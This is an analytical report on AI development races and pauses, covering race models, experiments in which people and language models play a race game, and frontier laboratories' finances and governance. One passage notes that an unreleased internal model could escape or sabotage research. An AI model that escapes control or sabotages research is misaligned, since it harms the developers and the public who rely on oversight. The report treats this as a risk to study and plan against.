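|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 8 months | under 2 months |
| 5% | 17 months | 3 months |
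| 6% | 35 months | 6 months |

A few months of secrecy would hardly matter to firms with fairly separate markets, but could ruin an agreement between firms that compete for the same customers. The frontier companies seem closer to the second kind. They could make pacing easier by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

The assumption that a model is harmless until its release seems doubtful, because an internal model could escape or sabotage research. A temporary pause like the one in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would cover internal models too. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret would also endanger itself from the start, which should make cheating somewhat less attractive than the table suggests.

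*Racing to Ruin* looks at a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never start again. Only development causes danger in this case, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and, now alone, will prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. One possible equilibrium is then that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

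Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each suspect their rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever, and detecting a rival's stop faster can do harm. Each firm would like to see its rival stop first, and faster detection makes waiting for that confirmation more attractive. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough. Firms that can resume at any time have less need to wait, so a pause that each side can reverse may be easier to start than a permanent one.

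### Three reasons to hurry

Gan's model covers the takeoff period, from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, three laboratories get through this period in 18 months. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Total computing power doubles every six months, so even a laboratory that uses a small share eventually reaches the end.

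Slowing down helps because safety knowledge accumulates with time. In the calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. But a slower laboratory also spends more months exposed to danger at each level. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If safety knowledge did not grow, this value would be negative, and neither the competing laboratories nor a common rule would slow development.

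A laboratory accepts a further month of delay only if the value of that month reaches a hurdle, which has three parts.

- **Discounting.** A month's delay makes future earnings worth 0.25% less. If the laboratories chose one pace together, this would be their whole hurdle.
- **The hazard externality.** This is the part of the added danger from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three businesses, but each laboratory counts only the loss of its own. With only a third of the harm in its sums, it demands three times as much hazard reduction for each month, which raises the hurdle by 0.5 points to 0.75%.
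- **The contest.** Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Each month gained is therefore worth another 2.5% to the laboratory, and this too counts three times over, adding 7.5 points.

The total is about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle for laboratories that decide together. If they agree on a common pace, the contest between them drops out of the calculation, because one of them wins the prize anyway.

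The next table shows the effect of removing one or both of the competitive forces. The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, excluding losses to everyone else.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
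| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule comes close to a pause because it leaves almost nothing for capability research. If governments would accept only a year's delay, the rule would achieve much less.

How much of the race comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The two shares average 65%. The forces multiply each other, so either one alone supports little research.

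If full speed is assumed to carry a 25% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second. The average is 44%, lower than in the main case, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. A common rule would still help, but it would lower the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

### One laboratory's restraint

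If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, its rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

When one laboratory nearly stops, most of the reduction in risk comes from its own absence. Each laboratory causes a third of the total hazard, so the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals kept going at their old speed. The rivals' slowdown accounts for the remaining four points. Milder restraint is about as effective in proportion. If a single laboratory limits itself to 10% research, the risk falls to 68%. A common 10% limit would lower it to 52%, so the single laboratory achieves 30% of that benefit.

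When one laboratory slows down, its rivals may not follow. Their odds of winning improve, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. But they are also in a closer contest with each other, which makes speed matter more. In Gan's main case, these two effects cancel exactly near the racing equilibrium. If the prize were smaller, the second effect would be stronger, and a slight slowdown by one laboratory would make its rivals speed up.

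### Why open publication would slow the race

Publishing all capability findings immediately would remove both the contest and the hazard externality, because each laboratory's research would advance a frontier they all share. One laboratory's extra work would bring arrival closer for everyone and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the laboratory would weigh earlier arrival against greater danger as the whole industry would. Total research effort would fall to 0.06%, the same level as under the common rule, whereas removing the contest alone leaves it at 0.33%.

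Publication could speed research up by letting laboratories build on each other's work. Gan sets this effect aside by treating the shared effort as the average of what the laboratories contribute. In the model, more productive sharing would lead them to contribute less. But if real laboratories kept up their research out of habit or optimism, publishing everything would speed up progress at the frontier.

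AI Futures Project relies on a similar incentive in a narrower proposal. Companies would publish the work they do on computing power reserved for safety, so a company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. The proposal requires much less openness than Gan's ideal case, so it leaves most of the competition in place.

### Where the calibration fails

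The 75% chance of catastrophe is a scenario input, not an estimate. AI Futures Project offered it "for the sake of example," along with the 18 months, the three companies, and a 40% risk under a system of safety regulation. Gan also assumes that the 40% applies to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and uses this to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard.

Gan also sets the strength of the contest by assumption rather than measurement. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then picks the sensitivity to a head start that makes this their best choice. The model therefore treats any hurry that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain as competition for the prize, even if it comes from national pride or scientific ambition.

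Four changes to the inputs break the fit, meaning that no strength of contest would make 50% research an equilibrium:

- a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months;
- a chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 11.8%;
- a remaining risk above about 49% after the 12-month pause;
- more than about 79% of the danger coming from having capable models in use, with the rest coming from training new ones.

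A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it reduces exposure more. Forecasts that Gan cites put the median length between 9 and 18 months, and some lengths in that range are too short for the calibration. Laboratories still race in these cases, and if the value of a head start stays at its original level, those facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff spend the maximum 95% on research.

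Shared danger fails to slow laboratories when they think the risk is low. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a laboratory using half its computing power for research would remove only 0.63% of cumulative hazard by delaying another month, which is below the 0.75% hurdle that applies even without a contest. Laboratories that put the danger at 10% would therefore use more than half their computing power for research even if there were no prize for coming first. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. A laboratory's speed alone therefore does not show whether it is chasing the prize or doubts the danger. The remedies differ, because a rule that shared out the prize would do little to slow a company that thought the risk was small.

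### What would decide between the models

The two models lead to different conclusions about voluntary restraint. Gan's laboratories would break a pledge to follow the common pace, because each requires an 8.3% reduction in hazard to accept a month's delay and gets only 0.25%. In the pacing model, a pledge can hold in the middle region because a firm that speeds up soon faces a racing rival. Gan's laboratories fix their research shares at the start, so none can respond if another defects. Gan acknowledges this limit and, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that can monitor each other and respond. Their restraint can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The pessimistic result is therefore best read as applying to pledges that nobody can check or enforce.

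The time it takes to detect and answer a secret advance is thus one of the most important quantities, and it must be short compared with the time it takes for a lead to become valuable. AI that speeds up its own development could make a lead valuable much sooner, and the same monitoring might then be too slow.

The models also differ about how long the danger lasts. In Gan's model, the danger ends with the takeoff period, so a laboratory can hope to rush through it. In the pacing model, firms that race forever move further and further above the safety threshold, and the danger never ends. Gan's 75% risk over 18 months averages a hazard of about 92% a year. At that rate, the two firms in the earlier examples would be far above the 12% cutoff and in the region that favours pacing. Racing would remain an equilibrium only if a year's progress against a rival that stood still multiplied a firm's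 profit about tenfold. The comparison is rough, since Gan puts three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. But whether shared danger restrains firms clearly depends in part on whether a finished superhuman system would end the danger or prolong it.

Whether shared danger slows a firm also depends on whose models cause the danger. In the pacing model, only the most capable firm's models do. A leader that slows can therefore remove the danger until its rival catches up, but a firm that is tied with a rival can't reduce the danger by stopping if the rival keeps racing. In Gan's model, each laboratory adds its own hazard, so any of the three can remove about a third of the total by itself. The pacing model fits a danger that arises at some level of capability, since the first firm to reach that level would trigger it, while Gan's model fits accidents that could happen at any laboratory.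 Records of serious incidents, and of how capable the systems involved were, would help show which model is more accurate.

If customers switch easily to whichever model is best, a small lead wins a lot of business but doesn't last. In the pacing model, β represents how much business a small lead wins, and a high β makes hidden progress more damaging. Gan instead assumes that one laboratory wins the prize for good. Data on how many customers a company loses when a rival releases a better model, and how many return later, could help estimate how much business a lead wins and how long it lasts.

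Finally, firms respond to how much danger they believe there is. In the pacing example, a company that puts the hazard at 2% a year would race, and that would be enough to make a rival that puts it at 6% race too, as in the game between A and B. Better evidence about the danger could slow both companies without any change in the prize, but only if it convinces the more doubtful one.

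## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

Whether a pause holds depends partly on what developers do when a rival speeds up. In the race models, that response is an assumption. The Anh Han, a researcher at Teesside University, and several colleagues have studied how people respond by having them play a simple race game for money. They later had language models play it too. The game comes from an earlier model of how careless development spreads.

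### How unsafe play spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers over many rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. In every round, each developer makes a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move has a cost and advances the developer at speed 1. An unsafe move is free and advances it at a higher speed, s, but makes it more likely to suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that always plays unsafe and p/2 for one that does so half the time.

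The developers compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than calculating their best strategy, so the model shows which habits would spread through the population.

Suppose the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, and set what each developer earns per round when two safe developers tie to 1. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish s times sooner and keep their earnings with probability 1 − p, so each earns s(1 − p) per round on average. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 2s(1 − p), while the safe one gets almost nothing. These payoffs imply two thresholds.

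- Everyone is better off playing safe when 1 is more than s(1 − p), which means that p is above 1 − 1/s.
- Safe play spreads when it earns more in a population split evenly between the two habits. That requires 1 to be more than 3s(1 − p), so p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though the developers would earn more if they all played safe. At p = 60%, for example, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each and a lone unsafe one gets 1.2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, a lone unsafe developer gets only 0.9 and would earn more by playing safe like its rival, which makes the game a stag hunt. Unsafe play still spreads, because a safe developer loses so much when it faces an unsafe one.

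Below 33%, the developers earn more by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could then do harm. But they measure welfare only by what the developers earn, which leaves out any damage to the public.

With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe team can win the prize from all the safe ones. But when the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more than winning it, safe play does well and can spread even where the developers would earn more by taking risks.

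Unsafe play also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. Unsafe play hardly changed when every developer had the same number of rivals, but fell considerably when a few had many rivals and most had few. Most leading AI companies compete with all the others, so the original model probably fits them better.

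### A race for two pounds

The human experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did not support its main hypotheses. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had preregistered these, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Instead, players chose unsafe moves 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, made no detectable difference.

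Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each acted as a company racing against one other participant. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Both players chose at the same time, then saw each other's move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

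In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe moves and 2 each if both chose unsafe ones. If only one chose an unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. Whoever had advanced furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback in which they lost everything. Its probability was the maximum risk times the share of their moves that were unsafe. The loser kept its small earnings and faced no risk.

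The expected payoffs below, in units, are for players who stick to one kind of move for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 60% and 90%, this is a stag hunt. A player choosing between these two strategies should play safe at 60% if it thinks its opponent is at least 68% likely to play safe, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough. So the theory seems to predict a big difference between the two groups.

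Real players could switch between moves, though, which may explain why the groups behaved alike. In a nine-round race, one unsafe move adds about 7 percentage points of risk when the maximum is 60% and 10 points when it is 90%, so the treatments differed little from one round to the next. One unsafe move is also enough to beat an opponent who always plays safe. Even at the 90% maximum, it raises the expected payoff in a nine-round race from 59 units to about 99, so permanent mutual safety was not stable at any level of risk in this game.

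After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its members played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. But the new group took part later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference in unsafe play was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits, so this is weak evidence that people respond to risk.

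### How players responded to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han then ran exploratory analyses to look for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Researchers who try several analyses after seeing the data are more likely to find a pattern by chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the results.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to copy their opponent's moves. In the fullest regression, the odds that a player would play unsafe were about 1.84 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one (coefficient 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a safe move would therefore have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one. This estimate applies to players who had just played safe themselves and whose position in the race was average.

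The preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair of players its own baseline level of unsafe play, gives a weaker result, with an odds ratio of about 1.33 that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response to the last move may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, only some of which settled into unsafe play.

If people do copy their opponents, copying could help or hurt a pause. A visible safe move would make the other player more likely to play safe too, which would fit the pacing model's middle region, where each firm paces if it expects the other to. But copying can trap both players in unsafe play once one of them starts.

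The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker, despite the paper's title. In the fullest regression, each extra step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296, so being one step further behind raises the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). In two simpler regressions, the estimate has the opposite sign. In the fullest one, the relationship holds only after both players have just played safe. If a player has just made an unsafe move, being ahead makes them slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

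Winners played unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points according to a later analysis of the same data. The rules guarantee such a gap, because both players make the same number of moves and only unsafe moves gain ground, so the winner is always the player who made more of them. The gap therefore doesn't explain why people took risks.

### Why a company might behave differently

Every participant had a rival and every race had the same prize, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han's recommendation to reduce competitive pressure is a reasonable inference from the theory, but their experiment did not test it.

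The stakes were also tiny. A participant who lost everything in the race still received a £2 fee for about 20 minutes' work, and someone who enjoys a gamble at those stakes might refuse it if they could lose a company. But a company also has investors and staff who may push it to take risks that an individual would refuse, so it isn't clear whether companies would take more or fewer risks than the participants did. Players also couldn't talk to each other or sign an agreement, and they couldn't stop, because even a safe move advanced them.

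The most important difference from frontier AI is that a player's unsafe moves threatened only that player's own earnings, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality, the danger that falls on others. Losing the race even protected players from a setback, so at a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing an opponent who always played unsafe could expect to earn more by staying half a step behind than by drawing level. Coming second gives no such protection in Tan's model.

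Han and colleagues did consider shared danger in their original model, by letting one developer's setback destroy some or all of a safe rival's earnings as well. When the prize dominates, this did not change the thresholds of 33% and 78%, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left for a setback to destroy. A catastrophe that took away far more than the developers' earnings from the race could change the result.

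An experiment could test this directly by letting one player's unsafe moves wipe out both players' earnings, or a sum set aside for people outside the game. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest other extensions relevant to a pause, including monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play by the same rules. Each model played copies of itself, and the researchers compared the models with the human participants over the first five rounds.

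| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the players' behavior differed more than their averages suggest. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Humans showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

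Some models also reacted to risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash played unsafe 100% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 72% at 60% and 54% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. As the payoffs above show, that policy gives the pair its best result when both players stick to one kind of move. But each copy of the model faced an opponent that behaved the same way, so the result doesn't show that the model would hold back against a more aggressive rival.

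The AI models also differed in how they responded to opponents. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

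The models' instructions affected their play more than any of this. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with how they played. A simulated race may therefore largely reproduce what its designer wrote in the prompt, which makes language models a poor substitute for people when testing how a pause would work.

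It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the researchers kept the rules but changed the story around them, the model's rate of unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. Larger models may well follow the race better, but they did not take the test.

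## How revenue, investors and compute contracts make stopping expensive

Unlike the players in these experiments, a frontier company has bills to pay and customers to lose. It needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, and it signs contracts for much of it years in advance. Anthropic's accounts show the consequences in most detail, because the company published them in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

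### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

A hypothetical laboratory with $60 billion of annual revenue and $50 billion of fixed compute costs has a surplus of $10 billion before other expenses. If it pauses alone for a year, its rivals release better models, and customers who provide a quarter of its revenue leave, its revenue falls to $45 billion. The compute bill stays at $50 billion, so the surplus becomes a $5 billion loss. Losing a sixth of its revenue would be enough to wipe out the surplus.

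The table varies the example, in billions of dollars. All the numbers are invented.

| | Revenue | Compute | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| The laboratory pauses alone and loses a quarter of its customers | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| The same, but it rents out a fifth of its compute at cost | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| All laboratories pause and 5% of customers leave | 57 | 50 | 7 |
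| The same, but $15 billion of new compute contracts begin | 57 | 65 | −8 |

A laboratory that paused in 2026 could probably have rented out its spare compute easily. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost it much more than compute under its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models. But whoever rented a paused laboratory's chips would quite likely be a rival, and the pause would then speed up everyone else. If all the laboratories paused together, far fewer customers would want the chips.

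Anthropic's real contracts closely resemble the example. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company must pay for much of its compute whether or not anyone uses it, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Reuters put the unavoidable share at about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in compute commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company earned in the second quarter alone.

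It is much less clear how many customers would leave. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes the slowdown partly to people disliking several of Anthropic's releases while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though it also mentions claims that summer demand is weaker. Still, 47% growth in three months doesn't suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers. Rijo gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier, including any who have since left, now spend about nine times as much in total. But Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout this period, so its accounts can't show how loyal customers would be to a company that had stopped.

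### Contracts that assume growth

A long pause could ruin a laboratory that signed contracts expecting to grow, even if it kept every customer. Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion of commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the year from 30 September 2026, a total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, and the rest is due by 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the company's total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because those contracts have no fixed price.

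From October 2027 to the end of 2030, these payments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the compute payments would exceed it by nearly $50 billion a year, even before salaries. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

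Anthropic has left itself some room for slow growth. Its chief executive, Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to grow faster about nine times out of ten. He said that buying too little compute would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. But a plan for slow growth doesn't necessarily cover a deliberate stop.

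Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash in September, and its share sales in November raised roughly another $105 billion. Even with no revenue, that would cover its compute commitments for more than two years, not counting wages and other costs. So a pause of a few months wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic. The financial pressure comes from the effect a pause would have on later revenue, and a company with less cash would feel it much sooner.

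### What investors have paid for

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Reuters reported that current and prospective investors had cut their valuations of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after it disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83 each and that they closed the first day at just over $97, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

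OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind, so its figures are less reliable. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Its latest valuation is the one it was seeking in a funding round, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised the same month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the compute figure in November 2025, and it may include plans as well as binding contracts. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, but Altman has said it will not happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

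| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | about $68 billion (third quarter times four) | near $70 billion (unnamed sources) |
| Valuation | about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $1.75 trillion at the first close, counting staff options and restricted shares | $852 billion in March 2026, about $1.4 trillion sought in September |
| Compute commitments | $900.9 billion, to 2045 | about $1.4 trillion over eight years |
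| Listing | 19 November 2026 | not in 2026 |

At the offer price, investors paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualised revenue. That makes sense only if they expect the company to become much bigger.

The large technology companies have made the same bet with their own money. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. By October, doubts that the spending would pay off quickly had caused a global sell-off in technology shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Meta was nevertheless trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Nervous investors could slow the race by refusing to fund it, but they could also make each company more anxious to show growth.

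### Who gains from speed

Some of Anthropic's largest shareholders also sell it compute. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and chip companies including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom joined a separate $26 billion investment. These companies gain from Anthropic's growth as owners and as suppliers. A short pause might cost them little as suppliers, since Anthropic would still have to pay under its existing contracts, but they would sell less if it stopped signing new ones.

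Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of Anthropic's seven founders. Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion. Staff could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year, so the people who would have to carry out a pause will be waiting to sell shares for much of 2027.

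An employee who argues for a pause may be asking colleagues to give up money they have already counted on. This doesn't prove that people who hold shares in AI companies would oppose a pause. Many people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies that pay them partly in shares, and someone with $20 billion can afford to lose some of it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that committed capital "will not let the companies slow down either". That seems too strong for Anthropic, where public shareholders can't outvote the founders. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares still closed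 17% above the offer price. Investors may have trusted him and thought caution was good for business, or they may have expected him never to slow down much, and we can't tell which from the price.

### What the safeguards can stop

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities as a result. This legal structure protects directors who choose to slow down, but it does little to make unwilling directors do so. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders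 can sue to enforce the balance, and they are the group most likely to lose money from a pause.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but it could appoint a board majority willing to. The founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, so outside investors can't take over the company and demand that it move faster. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board has a safety and risk committee, made up of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

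These arrangements protect Anthropic from outsiders better than from its own leaders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and they own large numbers of shares. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still has formal control. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, giving the OpenAI Foundation a stake of about 26% and the power to appoint the directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, and the foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI shares, so its charitable budget grows with the company's value. Anthropic's Trust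 has no such conflict. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) nevertheless treats Anthropic's public benefit status as more significant than OpenAI's foundation and suggests that some investors may pay less for Anthropic's shares because of that status.

There is no public evidence that the Trust or the foundation has ever stopped or delayed a product. Both companies halted some training in 2026, but neither body is known to have caused either halt. The closest thing to a test was in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. At the time, many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. The dispute was about whether the board could trust him, not about a particular product, and staff had other reasons to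 support him. Still, the board could not keep him out, despite having full legal power to remove a chief executive.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful test for such powers. A company should name the person who can stop a system, say when that power took effect, publish a number that outsiders can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power. The powers of both the Trust and the foundation remain unproven by that standard.

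### The savings from slowing down

Slower training saves money only on compute that a company can cancel. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If it had managed without its $5.0 billion of short-term compute and lost no revenue, it would have made a profit of about $4.4 billion. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of this compute went to research, but a company that stopped training could presumably give up its most expensive compute first.

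A company that paused frontier development could use its research compute to serve customers. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its compute. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve paying customers and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar of compute that served customers. At that rate, moving a quarter of the research compute to customers would have brought in about $10 billion more. This is a rough upper bound, because nobody outside the company knows how much demand it turned away at current prices, and some of that demand might disappear if a rival had a better model.

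Many businesses have plenty left to do with existing models. The National cites a Stanford survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, although few used AI agents in any given department. It also cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimating that people used generative AI for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but reorganising a company takes years, and a hospital or bank that has just connected a model to its records might welcome a year without a new one.

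Customers also pay for qualities other than capability. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a costly race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. A laboratory that paused could still make its products more reliable and cheaper to run. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Such work could undermine a strict pause, however, because the methods that make a model cheaper to run can also make it cheaper to train a stronger one.

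Long customer contracts would also make it easier to pause. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. If most of its revenue came from such contracts, a quarter of its customers couldn't leave during a short pause.

### When caution pays

The biggest commercial argument for caution is that a disaster could destroy the company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can compare the value of avoiding such a disaster with the cost of a pause.

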